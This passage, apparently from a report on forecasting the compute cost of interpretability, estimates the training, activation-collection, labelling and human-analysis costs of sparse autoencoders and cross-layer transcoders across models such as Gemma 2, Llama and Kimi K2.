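The compute needed to train a CLT rises faster with depth, because each feature needs a separate set of decoder weights for every layer it helps reproduce. A feature in the first of 26 layers writes to all 26, while a feature in the last layer writes to one. If the features are spread evenly across L layers, the average feature writes to (L+1)/2 of them.

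Let M now be the total number of features across all layers. The encoder still has M·d parameters, but the decoder has M·d·(L+1)/2. Adding them together and multiplying by 6 FLOP per parameter per token gives

CLT training ≈ 3·M·d·T·(L+3)

If each layer has the same number of features, M grows in proportion to L, so the total compute grows with the square of the depth. The compute ratio becomes E·(L+3)/24 × T/D, where E is each layer's expansion factor. Unlike the ratio for SAEs, it rises as models get deeper, even if E and T/D stay the same.

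Ameisen and colleagues published estimates for two possible CLTs on Gemma 2, which make it possible to check the formula:

| | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 26 | 42 |
| Dimension of activations | 2,304 | 3,584 |
| Features in total | 2 million | 5 million |
| Training tokens | 1 billion | 3 billion |
| FLOP from the formula | 4.0 × 10²⁰ | 7.3 × 10²¹ |
| FLOP estimated by Ameisen and colleagues | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 6.9 × 10²¹ |
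| Time on Nvidia H100 chips | about 210 hours | about 3,844 hours |
| Pretraining FLOP | 3.1 × 10²² | 4.4 × 10²³ |
| Compute ratio | 1.2% | 1.6% |

The formula gives results about 5% above both estimates. The chip-hours are calculated by assuming that an H100 runs at half its peak speed, which gives about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per hour.

The ratios are low because the dictionaries train on little text. Counted the same way, the CLT for Gemma 2 9B would have about 400 billion parameters, over 40 times as many as the model, but it would train on less than a two-thousandth as much text. Each ratio also covers only one training run. Training five versions, as Lieberum and colleagues did for their SAEs, would raise the ratios to about 6% and 8%.

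A lab could instead train a separate transcoder for each layer. With the same number of features, this would take about a seventh as much compute for Gemma 2 2B and an eleventh as much for Gemma 2 9B. But Ameisen and colleagues found that, with the same training compute, CLTs matched or outperformed per-layer transcoders, depending on the measure, because CLTs need far fewer features to reach the same performance.

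### Sparse kernels

Most of the computation in a CLT is wasted. For any one token, only about a hundred of its millions of features are active, but a standard matrix multiplication also processes the ones whose strength is zero. A sparse kernel, a low-level program for the chip, avoids this by looking up only the decoder weights of the active features. The encoder still has to calculate every feature's strength to find the active ones.

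With the decoder using almost no compute, the encoder accounts for most of what remains. The encoder's compute is proportional to the number of features, so it grows linearly with depth if each layer has the same number. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that sparse kernels and more efficient communication between chips could cut the FLOP by a factor of up to L/2, or 13 for Gemma 2 2B and 21 for Gemma 2 9B. This would bring both compute ratios down to about 0.1%. They hadn't implemented this, and expected data transfer between chips to become the more likely bottleneck if they did.

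Google DeepMind did implement it in *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), using a variant of sparse kernels developed by Leo Gao, the lead author of the OpenAI work on GPT-4. *Gemma Scope 2* reports that the effective FLOP for its multi-layer dictionaries then grew approximately linearly with the number of layers, instead of quadratically.

Such kernels matter for wide SAEs too, as Gao's project shows. Its largest SAE had 16 million features and trained on 40 billion tokens from one layer of GPT-4. OpenAI hasn't published the dimension of GPT-4's activations, but if it were 10,000, a dense run of that size would take about 8 × 10²² FLOP, more than all of Gemma Scope.

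Sparse kernels don't reduce the number of parameters, which still grows with the square of the model's depth. The usual training algorithm also stores two running averages for each weight. In 32-bit precision, the weights and averages for the 400-billion-parameter CLT above would fill the memory of about 60 H100s. McDougall and colleagues divided the decoder weights among many chips and saved training time by starting from features that their single-layer dictionaries had already learned. Even so, they trained CLTs only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters. For the larger models, which have up to 27 billion parameters, their multi-layer dictionaries were crosscoders that covered four layers.

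The savings also don't start immediately. Draye and colleagues found that the sparse method is faster only once the number of active features falls below roughly 50 at an expansion factor of 16, or 100 at a factor of 32. Their software therefore starts with ordinary multiplication and switches to the sparse method when the dictionary is sparse enough. In their main run, which trained a CLT for Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, the number of active features had fallen below 100 by the time training was a third complete.

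That run had 65,536 features in each of 16 layers and took 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 chip-hours. The dense formula gives 3.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which would take about 20 chip-hours at half of peak speed. The chips therefore ran at less than a tenth of their peak, and a budget based on FLOP alone would have been too low by a factor of almost seven.

Similar runs can also take very different amounts of chip time. *Teach the Way It Thinks* (2026) describes training two SAEs on the same 80 gigabytes of text with the same expansion factor. One, for a single layer of the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, took 116 hours of Nvidia A100 time. The other, for a slightly smaller Qwen model, took 352 hours.

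### A trillion-parameter model

Apart from GPT-4, the models in these examples have at most 35 billion parameters. *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a run on Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Goodfire collected activations from one layer of the model while it processed 3 billion tokens. It trained an SAE on those activations and used the resulting features to steer the model's reasoning as it worked.

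Goodfire ran the model on nodes of eight GPUs, each of which processed 14,000 tokens per second. Ten nodes together processed 140,000 tokens per second and finished in six hours, so the job took

10 nodes × 8 GPUs × 6 hours = 480 GPU-hours

Kimi K2 is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 32 billion of its parameters for each token, and the compute needed to run it depends on this number rather than on its total parameter count. Collecting activations from 3 billion tokens therefore took 2 × 32 billion × 3 billion, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Moonshot pretrained the model on about 15.5 trillion tokens, which took roughly 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Collecting the activations for one layer took about 0.006% of pretraining compute, which matches the term T/(3D).

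The share is higher in GPU-hours, because Goodfire's GPUs spent much of their time on things other than arithmetic. If they were H100s, they ran at about 11% of peak speed. Pretraining at half of peak would take about 1.65 million H100-hours, and 480 hours is 0.03% of that.

Reaching even this speed took considerable engineering. At 100 tokens per second, Goodfire's example of a naive rate, the job would have taken almost a year. Goodfire modified a program built to serve models to many users at once, and had the model only read existing text. Reading is much faster than generating because the model can process many tokens in parallel. The company also had to copy activations off the GPUs without interrupting the model. The compressed data came to about 33 terabytes, or 11 kilobytes per token.

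Collecting the activations for a single layer can easily take more compute than training the SAE on them. Collection requires running the whole model, or at least every layer up to the chosen one, while training involves only one dictionary. By the formulas above, running the whole model takes 2L/E times as much compute as training one SAE. Goodfire doesn't give the width of its SAE, but with Kimi K2's 61 layers and an assumed expansion factor of 16, collection would take between seven and eight times as much compute as training.

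A more typical small project shows the same pattern. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) describes SAEs that each have 131,072 features and were trained on the activations of one layer, over 500 million tokens, in a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Training one for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B takes about 3.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or less than two H100-hours at half the GPU's peak speed. Running the whole model over the same text takes about 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

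Collecting activations from all 61 layers of Kimi K2 would take no extra computation, but storing them would take about 2 petabytes. Training one SAE per layer with an expansion factor of 16 would take about 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 0.06% of pretraining compute. SAEs of that width trained on 3 billion tokens might not capture enough of such a large model, and the compute needed rises steeply with fuller coverage.

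### Published runs compared

The table below lists the runs from the smallest compute ratio to the largest. The FLOP figures cover only a dense calculation of dictionary training, except for Kimi K2, where they cover only collection. They exclude failed runs and feature labelling.

The ratios differ by a factor of about 100,000, partly because some projects cover one layer while others cover the whole model several times over, and partly because models are pretrained on different amounts of text. The sets of SAEs for Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 2 2B both have 66,000 features at three sites in every layer, yet the ratio for Gemma 2 2B is 19 times higher. Alibaba pretrained Qwen3 1.7B on about 36 trillion tokens, 18 times as many as Google used for Gemma 2 2B. A ratio can therefore be low because pretraining was long, rather than because the dictionaries took little compute to train.

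| Run | Layers covered | Width | Tokens | FLOP | Compute ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, one SAE (*Your LLM, Your Style*) | 1 of 32 | 131,000 | 0.5 billion | 3.2 × 10¹⁸ | 0.0004% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking, collection only (Goodfire) | 1 of 61 | Not published | 3 billion | 1.9 × 10²⁰ | 0.006% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, CLT (Draye and colleagues) | All 16 | 1 million in total | 0.3 billion | 3.7 × 10¹⁹ | 0.05% |
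| Qwen3 1.7B, one set of SAEs (He and colleagues) | All 28, three sites each | 66,000 per site | 5 billion | 6.8 × 10²⁰ | 0.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B, CLT, estimate (Ameisen and colleagues) | All 26 | 2 million in total | 1 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁰ | 1.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B, one set of SAEs (Lieberum and colleagues) | All 42, three sites each | 131,000 per site | 8 billion | 6.0 × 10²¹ | 1.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B, CLT, estimate (Ameisen and colleagues) | All 42 | 5 million in total | 3 billion | 6.9 × 10²¹ | 1.6% |
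| Gemma 2 2B, one set of SAEs (Lieberum and colleagues) | All 26, three sites each | 66,000 per site | 8 billion | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 3.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B, all SAEs in Gemma Scope (Lieberum and colleagues) | All 42, three sites each | 16,000 to 1 million per site | 4 to 16 billion | 4.4 × 10²² | 10% |
| Gemma 2 2B, all dictionaries in Gemma Scope (Lieberum and colleagues) | All 26, three sites each | 16,000 to 1 million per site | 4 to 16 billion | 1.4 × 10²² | 46% |

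## How the cost grows with larger models and fuller coverage

Eight of the ten runs in the table above took less than 4% of the compute used to pretrain the model, but they captured only part of what the model represents. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic judged that finding all the features in all the layers of a model would take "much more compute than the total compute needed to train the underlying models". They reached this view after training some of the largest dictionaries of the time on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model.

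### Three dictionaries for one layer

Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, all on the residual stream at the model's middle layer. Each SAE had fewer than 300 active features on an average token and explained at least 65% of the variance in that layer's activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. Anthropic hasn't published the model's size, so outsiders can't calculate a compute ratio for these runs.

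Templeton and colleagues called a feature dead if it didn't activate once in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% of the features were dead in the smallest SAE, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest. The largest SAE's dictionary was 32 times as wide as the smallest's but had only about 12 times as many live features, or about 12 million.

Even the largest SAE had clear gaps. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of the boroughs. They don't know how to recognise a complete set of features, but think it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of one.

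A complete set of features may not exist, because features may keep splitting as the dictionary gets wider. The smallest SAE had one feature for San Francisco, the middle one had two related features, and the largest had eleven that were more specific. A forecaster therefore needs a narrower target, such as a feature for every concept above a certain frequency.

### Rare concepts need wide dictionaries

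Templeton and colleagues found that the rarer a concept is in text, the wider a dictionary has to be to include it. They took between 100 and 200 concepts from each of four categories (chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables), counted how often each name appeared in text resembling the training data, and checked whether the SAEs had a feature for it. A dictionary with N live features had an even chance of including a concept that appeared slightly less than once in N tokens. By this rule, a dictionary needs about a billion live features to have an even chance of including a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens.

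Wider dictionaries also need more training text. If each concept has to appear a fixed number of times in the text for a dictionary to learn it, the text required grows in proportion to the width. Training compute is proportional to width multiplied by text, so it grows with the square of the width.

Suppose a lab trained an SAE on the residual stream of every layer of Gemma 2 9B, with no dead features and 1,000 tokens per feature. That token count is fairly low, since OpenAI's SAE with 16 million features trained on about 2,500 tokens per feature. The formula for SAE training gives these costs.

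| Live features per layer | Rarest concept likely to be included | Compute ratio, one layer | Compute ratio, all 42 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | Once in a million tokens | 0.01% | 0.4% |
| 10 million | Once in 10 million tokens | 1% | 41% |
| 100 million | Once in 100 million tokens | 97% | 41 times pretraining |
| 1 billion | Once in a billion tokens | 97 times pretraining | 4,100 times pretraining |

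Covering all layers with dictionaries of about 16 million features each takes as much compute as pretraining. These dictionaries would still tend to miss concepts that appear less than once in 16 million tokens. Gemma 2 9B trained on 8 trillion tokens, so a concept of that frequency would have appeared about 500,000 times in its training data, and one that appears once in a billion tokens about 8,000 times. The model therefore had many opportunities to learn concepts that dictionaries trained on a realistic compute budget would miss.

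The bottom row is a long extrapolation because it applies a rule based on single-word concepts in one layer of one model to dictionaries with 80 times as many live features as the largest one tested. A model may also represent many rare concepts by combining common ones. Templeton and colleagues point out that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. A crosscoder could also avoid learning the same feature 42 times.

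The amount of text needed might also grow more slowly. Gao and colleagues found that for GPT-4 it grew as dictionary width to the power of 0.65. At that rate, a dictionary ten times as wide would take 45 times as much compute instead of 100 times, though they don't expect the relationship to hold at every width.

Newer work separates the total number of training tokens from the number of different activations among them, which these estimates combine. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of Llama 3.1 8B. They fixed the total amount of training and varied how much of it repeated the same stored activations. Quality rose quickly as they added new activations, then levelled off. With the largest training budget, it levelled off at 20 to 40 million different activations for an SAE with 16,000 features, and at 160 to 320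 million for one with 128,000. Both ranges work out to at least 1,200 activations per feature, which supports the assumption that the data requirement grows in proportion to the number of features.

A dictionary can't learn a concept that is missing from the stored activations, however many times it is trained on them. If tokens were independent, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would have an 85% chance of being absent from a store of 160 million tokens. Koriagin and colleagues measured the plateau by average reconstruction quality, which such a rare concept hardly affects. Their stores are large enough for good average reconstruction, but may be much too small to find rare features.

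### How slowly the error falls

Reconstruction error offers another way to estimate the cost of completeness, without deciding what counts as a concept. Gao and colleagues trained SAEs of many sizes on one layer of GPT-4 and fitted a curve to the lowest error they could reach with a given amount of compute:

error = 0.09 + 0.056 · C^(−0.084)

C is the compute used to train the SAE, as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining compute. An error of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an error of 1 means the SAE does no better than always guessing the average activation. The 0.09 is the error that more compute can't remove, and the second term is the reducible error.

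The small exponent makes progress expensive. Ten times as much compute lowers the reducible error by only 18%. Halving it requires multiplying compute by

2^(1/0.084) ≈ 3,800

Gao and colleagues' runs, each on a single layer, used roughly between a billionth and a hundred-thousandth of GPT-4's pretraining compute. At the top of that range, the curve gives a total error of 0.24, of which 0.15 is reducible. Halving the reducible part would take 3.8% of GPT-4's pretraining compute and bring the total error to 0.16. Halving it again, still for one layer, would take 147 times GPT-4's pretraining compute and bring the total to 0.13.

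Gao and colleagues have reservations about this curve because it compares dictionaries of different widths, and a wider dictionary can reach a lower error without having better features. They also trained SAEs until they stopped improving and fitted a second equation that accounts for the number of features active per token. With 50 active features, halving the reducible error requires a dictionary about 46 times as wide. Combined with their estimate of the text required, that means about 550 times as much compute. The second equation also gives a floor of 0.19, about twice the floor from the first. So halving the reducible error might take hundreds or thousands of times as much compute, and the floor isn't well established.

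Even OpenAI's largest SAE leaves enough error to worsen GPT-4's predictions. With the SAE inserted, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

Language models improve slowly as compute increases, so a fairly small loss of accuracy can correspond to a large difference in compute, and this result doesn't mean that the SAE missed 90% of the features. Gao and colleagues prefer to measure the loss in compute because the usual measure compares the SAE with deleting the layer's activations altogether. Deletion does so much damage that even a poor reconstruction scores well, which is how the same SAE could score 98.2%. The result covers only one layer, and replacing the activations at every layer would probably do more damage.

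### Some layers are harder than others

A lab can't estimate the cost of covering a whole model by multiplying the cost of one layer by the number of layers, because a wider dictionary may help more in some layers than in others. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) used 844 SAEs from Gemma Scope to fit a separate scaling law for each of the 68 layers across Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Widening the dictionary helped less in the middle and final layers, and more around five sixths of the way through the model.

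OpenAI trained its GPT-4 dictionaries at about five sixths of the model's depth. If GPT-4 resembles Gemma 2 in this respect, a budget based on OpenAI's results would be too low for many other layers. Small differences in the exponent also greatly change the dictionary width needed. If error falls as width to the power of −0.15, halving the error takes a dictionary about 100 times as wide, compared with about 1,000 times for an exponent of −0.10.

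Zaher and colleagues attribute these differences to the shape of the activations. A dictionary adds together a few straight directions, but the activations may lie on a curved surface, as with some cyclic concepts that form circles. Approximating a curve with straight pieces leaves an error, and a sharper curve needs more pieces. In Gemma 2 9B, a measure of curvature alone accounted for 93% of the variation between layers in how much a wider dictionary helped.

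Curvature and the number of dimensions the activations vary in tend to rise together in real models, so the researchers also trained small SAEs on 150 artificial datasets where they could change the two separately. The number of dimensions mostly determined how quickly the error fell with width, and curvature mostly determined how much error remained at the largest width. The SAEs reconstructed completely flat datasets almost perfectly.

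There is much less evidence about the floor in real models. Most layers in Gemma Scope have SAEs of only two widths, too few to tell a floor from a slow decline. Zaher and colleagues could fit a floor at only six layers, three in each model. In both models, the floor was higher at layers with more curvature and more dimensions. The Gemma Scope SAEs also trained on different amounts of text depending on their width, which could distort the comparison. If the floors are real, no amount of compute will let an ordinary SAE capture everything, and labs will need dictionaries that can represent curved structures.

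### Does the relative cost rise with model size?

Sharkey and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that dictionaries cost more as models grow, but that it was unclear whether the relative cost grows more slowly or more quickly than the model. They noted that nobody had publicly applied dictionaries at every possible place in a model, so even the cost at a single model size was uncertain.

Under the compute-ratio formula, the ratio of dictionary-training compute to pretraining compute stays the same as models grow if the expansion factor and the ratio of dictionary tokens to pretraining tokens stay the same. The open questions are how much wider a dictionary must be to cover a larger model equally well, and how much more text the extra width requires.

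Suppose a developer builds a model with ten times as many parameters and trains it on ten times as much text. If depth and dimension grow at the same rate, each rises by a factor of about 2.2. The table shows how the compute ratio changes for different increases in width.

| Increase in dictionary width | Change in compute ratio if text grows in line with width | Change if text grows as width to the power of 0.65 |
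|---|---|---|
| 2.2-fold (same expansion factor) | × 0.22 | × 0.16 |
| 4.6-fold | × 1.0 | × 0.58 |
| 10-fold | × 4.6 | × 2.1 |
| 30-fold | × 42 | × 13 |

The relative cost falls if equal coverage of the larger model takes a dictionary less than 4.6 times as wide, or 6.4 times under the more favourable assumption about text, and rises if it takes a wider one. If the developer trained the larger model on the same amount of text as the smaller one, every figure in the table would be ten times as high. A dense CLT would multiply the relative cost by a further 2.2 or so, because its cost also rises with depth.

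A lab that keeps its expansion factor constant, as Alibaba did for most of Qwen-Scope, is in the first row. Its compute ratio would fall as its models grew, but its coverage might fall as well, so a declining ratio doesn't show that the same coverage takes less compute.

Gao and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on how much width larger models need. They trained SAEs on models built like GPT-4 whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of up to about a million. With the same number of active features, larger models needed wider dictionaries to reach the same error, and adding width reduced the error more slowly. This rules out using the same dictionary width for ever larger models, but it doesn't show which row of the table is right, because even the first row allows for some increase in width.

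The rule about rare concepts gives a more pessimistic answer. If a model trained on ten times as much text learns concepts ten times rarer, a dictionary that covers them needs ten times the width, and the compute ratio rises by a factor of 2 to 5. But nobody has measured how the rarity of the concepts a model represents changes with its size. To settle the question, a lab would first need a measure of coverage that works across a series of models, and would then have to train dictionaries to equal coverage on each of them.

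On present evidence, the relative cost probably rises if rare concepts must be included, but may well fall if only the common ones are needed. Forecasters should state which level of coverage they assume.

### Ways to reduce the cost

Templeton and colleagues concluded that the cost of finding every feature "won't be tenable" without much more efficient algorithms. Gao and colleagues made one early improvement by reducing the number of dead features. They changed how they initialised the SAE and added a loss term that gives dead features a training signal. Only 7% of the features in their 16-million-feature SAE were dead. At that rate, Anthropic's 12 million live features would have fitted in a dictionary of about 13 million features instead of 34 million, which would have cut the compute by a factor of 2.6 for the same amount of text.

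Both teams also suggested dividing a dictionary into parts and using only one part at a time. *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (Mudide, Engels and colleagues, 2024) does this by splitting the features among many small SAEs, called experts. A small routing network sends each activation to one expert, so only that expert runs. On GPT-2 small, these Switch SAEs often needed only about a tenth of the compute to reach the same error as ordinary SAEs.

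The saving came with some loss of quality at a given width. Because only one expert handles each activation, several experts may need copies of the same feature, and 5% to 10% of the features were near-duplicates. Switch SAEs therefore needed more features in total, although the gap shrank as the dictionaries grew. They also worked less well on the outputs of attention and MLP components than on the residual stream.

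Another option is to store numbers with fewer bits. In *How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, published by Goodfire, chanind-goodfire tested eleven ways of doing this on Gemma 2 2B. The best saving came from storing the weights in 16 bits and the optimiser's running averages in 8. An SAE with 262,000 features then needed 45% of the memory and trained 1.41 times as fast.

Standard benchmarks showed no loss of quality, but the SAE's error on rare, unusually large activations was 23 times as high as with full precision. Randomising how the optimiser rounds its numbers reduced this to about twice as high and took only 1.6% more time. At 4 bits, the benchmark scores got worse too. A search for completeness needs a dictionary that works on rare inputs, so average quality isn't enough to judge a cheaper method.

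Training repeatedly on the same activations, as Koriagin and colleagues did, mainly saves storage. Their runs needed between an eighth and a sixty-fourth of the usual space, but each SAE still trained on the same total number of tokens. Reuse also means running the model less often, which helps when collecting activations takes more compute than training the SAEs. In the single-layer Llama 3.1 8B project described earlier, an eightfold reduction in collection would cut total compute by a factor of about 2.7. The saving would be smaller in a project that trains wide dictionaries for every layer, because collection is already a small share of its compute.

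Labs can also adapt dictionaries they already have. A chat model is a further-trained version of a base model, so a lab can start with the base model's dictionary and train it further for the chat model. If adapting took 10% of the usual training compute, dictionaries for both models would take 1.1 times the compute of one, which is 45% less than training both from scratch. The saving for a pair can never exceed half. Some further training is probably necessary. Sharkey and colleagues cite work in which SAEs trained on ordinary pretraining text generally lacked good features for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chats had them.

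Google DeepMind used a similar method in Gemma Scope 2, starting multi-layer dictionaries from single-layer ones. For a dense CLT on Gemma 2 2B, training the single-layer transcoders first would add about a seventh to the cost. If starting from them halved the CLT's own training, the total cost would fall by 36%, or by half if the lab already had the transcoders.

Some improvements in quality instead require more compute. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) addresses the problem that SAEs with different random starting points learn different features. An ordinary SAE calculates all its feature strengths in a single step. The paper's method, ConSDL, searches over many steps for the best combination of features for each activation, and only then updates the dictionary. Across two language models and two vision models, its features were 17.6% more consistent between runs than the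 average of six kinds of SAE, and its feature strengths were 35.9% more consistent. Compared with the best existing method on each measure, the gains were 1.9% and 13.3%.

Each search step uses the whole dictionary, which takes about a third of the FLOP of an ordinary training step if the calculation is dense. A 30-step search would therefore increase training compute about tenfold, cancelling the saving from a Switch SAE. A lab could recover some of that compute if it no longer had to train several dictionaries to check which features recur. Choi and colleagues tested only small models, with dictionaries of up to about 12,000 features, and don't claim that the gains extend to models with billions of parameters.

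### One-off savings or a trend?

Most of these savings are limited. Cutting dead features from 65% to 7% leaves only 7% to remove. A sparse kernel can skip inactive features only once, and reducing precision already causes problems at 4 bits. There is more room to add experts, since Mudide and colleagues tried up to 128, but doing so also increases duplication.

Even combined, these savings would leave SAEs far from complete coverage. According to Mudide and colleagues, sparse kernels can speed up every major calculation in SAE training except the encoder's first pass. That would cut the FLOP by a factor of up to about five. If this saving did not overlap with the tenfold saving from Switch SAEs or the 1.41-fold speed-up from lower precision, the three together would make training about 70 times as efficient. On Gao and colleagues' first curve, using the saved compute to train a larger dictionary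 would lower the reducible error by only 30%.

Progress in other areas of software also comes from separate improvements, each with its own limit, and these can still add up to a steady trend. To see whether interpretability has such a trend, researchers would need to measure the compute required to reach the same coverage of the same model year after year. The published savings don't form such a series because they come from different models, and some are reported in FLOP while others are reported in memory, storage or time.

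A forecaster can reasonably include the efficiency gains that labs have already demonstrated and treat another tenfold improvement by 2030 as one scenario. The evidence doesn't support assuming that efficiency will keep improving by a fixed percentage each year. Progress seems more likely to reduce the compute needed for dictionaries of roughly today's quality than to produce complete ones, unless someone finds a method with a better scaling exponent or trains models whose workings are easier to separate in the first place. Sharkey and colleagues favour exploring the last option because it could avoid using compute for both training and decomposition, but many attempts so far have produced less capable models.

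## Costs beyond dictionary training

After training a dictionary, a lab still has to find out what the features mean and how they combine to produce an answer. The compute ratios above leave this work out, although labelling and checking the features can take more compute than training the dictionary. Working out how the features combine mostly takes skilled people's time.

### Labelling the features

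*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes an open-source pipeline for labelling features. The pipeline runs the model and its dictionary over 10 million tokens of text and records where each feature is active. It then prompts a language model, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, to describe each feature from 40 short passages that activate it, with the active words marked. One feature was active on phrases such as "circle back" and "were forced to retreat", and Llama described it as words for directional movement, often a return or a reversal.

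Finally, a language model tests the description on new passages. In detection scoring, it picks out the passages that activate the feature. In fuzzing, it judges whether the marked words are the ones that activate the feature. In simulation, an older method, it predicts how strongly the feature responds to every token. Simulation takes at least five times as many tokens as fuzzing or detection, but its scores had a rank correlation of 0.60 with human ratings, compared with 0.59 for detection and 0.69 for fuzzing.

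Paulo and colleagues put the cost of labelling at $200 per million features, or $6,000 for a dictionary of 30 million, the size of Anthropic's largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku. This is probably too low, because the 40 passages for each feature total 1,280 tokens. Reading them would cost about $440 per million features at the price implied by their scoring costs, about $0.34 per million tokens.

Prices differ between models and keep changing, so the number of tokens is a better basis for a forecast. The table shows the cost of labeling 30 million features at three prices, assuming that each label takes 2,000 input tokens, including instructions, and 50 output tokens, and that output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens.

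| Task | Input tokens per feature | $0.10 per million input tokens | $1 per million | $10 per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a label | 2,000 | $7,000 | $68,000 | $680,000 |
| Scoring it by detection and fuzzing | 36,600 | $120,000 | $1.2 million | $12 million |
| Scoring it by simulation, token by token | 496,900 | $2.2 million | $22 million | $220 million |

The lower prices are probably more relevant, because labelling doesn't seem to need a frontier model. Labels by Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored only slightly higher than labels by Llama 3.1 70B, and both were similar to human-written labels. About 70% of the input for detection and fuzzing is the same for every feature, so a provider that discounts repeated text would charge less.

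Small projects can pay more per feature. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports spending about $50 on 540 features, $5 on labels and $45 on scoring. At that rate, 30 million features would cost about $2.8 million.

These sums are small compared with the cost of a frontier model, but the compute is large compared with what it takes to train a dictionary. Ameisen and colleagues estimated the compute needed to train a CLT with 5 million features on Gemma 2 9B. Labelling its features with a 70-billion-parameter model would take about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, a fifth of the CLT's training compute. Scoring every label by detection and fuzzing would take 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, almost four times the CLT's training compute. Including labelling and scoring would raise the compute ratio from 1.6% to about 8%. Reusing the computation for the repeated instructions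 would reduce the compute for scoring to roughly that of training.

A lab can avoid most of this cost by scoring only a sample of the labels. A sample is enough to measure average quality, but not to confirm the label of a particular feature that an audit depends on. Labelling also becomes a smaller share of the total cost as dictionaries grow, because its cost rises in proportion to the number of features, while training compute can rise with the square of that number.

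Rare features are harder to label because the pipeline has to find examples of them first. In one 131,000-feature SAE for Gemma 2 9B, 15% of the features were never active in 10 million tokens, although using longer passages or text closer to the training data reduced that share. Finding 40 examples of a feature that activates once in a billion tokens would take about 40 billion tokens of text.

Some labels will also fail to describe what a feature does. Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model produce words related to reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple pattern. Describing such features requires changing their strength and observing the model's output, which takes additional compute.

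### Reading the graphs

Researchers use attribution graphs to study how a model reached an answer, which feature labels alone don't explain. These graphs link features to an output, as in the earlier "DAG" example. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) used the 30-million-feature CLT to produce them for Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers examined the features in the graph and grouped related ones by hand, for instance into "Texas" and "say a capital". The simplified graph suggested that the model first identified Texas and then combined it with "capital" to reach Austin. When the researchers tested this by replacing the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento".

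Interpreting the graph for one prompt takes an experienced person about two hours, according to a podcast from Neuronpedia, a website that hosts dictionaries and graphs. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) gives an estimate of a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words.

Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, though they say the share is hard to measure precisely. At two hours per graph, each success takes about eight hours, or less if researchers quickly abandon the failures. Someone who spent 1,800 hours a year on this would read 900 graphs and gain insight from about 225 of them. Even the successful graphs captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

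Each graph also covers only one prompt. Lindsey, Ameisen and other researchers from five organisations pointed out in a later review that a graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general. Finding the general method requires comparing many graphs. By the time of the review, users had generated over 7,000 graphs on Neuronpedia. At two hours each, one person working full time would need almost eight years to read them all.

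Modern models often reason over thousands of words before answering. If the time needed to read a graph grew in proportion to the length of the text, a chain of reasoning 100 times as long as today's test prompts would take at least 200 hours to analyse. A forecaster who expects people to do this work should treat their hours as a separate limit, because more compute produces more graphs but doesn't help people read them faster. AI agents could remove that limit if they learn to analyse graphs reliably.

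Engineers' time may be another constraint. In a post about the engineering challenges of interpretability, Anthropic predicted that engineering would be a major bottleneck to progress. The post was also a recruitment advertisement, but the storage and communication problems described earlier support the prediction.

### How long would a full explanation be?

The hours per graph would matter less if researchers eventually assembled a complete explanation of the model, but one critic argues that such an explanation probably couldn't be much shorter than the network itself. A 10-terabyte model would need an explanation of about 10 terabytes, or some 10 million copies of *Moby-Dick*. Using human concepts might shorten it by a factor of 100, to 100,000 copies. The critic put the chance of full success before AI massively speeds up the research at about 5%.

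A dictionary may not shorten the description of a network. The CLT for Gemma 2 9B would be far larger than the model and would still reproduce it imperfectly. A defender of dictionaries replied that researchers need to describe the network together with everything it does on its data, which is a much larger object than the network alone. If they can explain its behaviour on each new text using features and circuits they already understand, the whole description could be much shorter than one that treats every text separately. A sceptic objected that nobody had precisely defined the length of such a description, and that anyone willing to lose some accuracy could also get a shorter one by training a smaller model.

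The defender also argued that many uses need only part of the explanation. Auditing a model for deception might require explaining just 0.0001% of the network, while methods that keep working under further training might require more than 99.99%. These percentages are guesses, but they illustrate how much the required share depends on the use. For the 10-terabyte model, 0.0001% is 10 megabytes, or about ten times the length of *Moby-Dick*, which a small team could read in a few weeks.

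But the team would first have to find the right 10 megabytes. If that requires searching most of the model, the search would still take substantial resources, even if reading those 10 megabytes takes few. A forecast for a narrow target should therefore budget separately for finding the relevant mechanism and for explaining it.

### Linear probes
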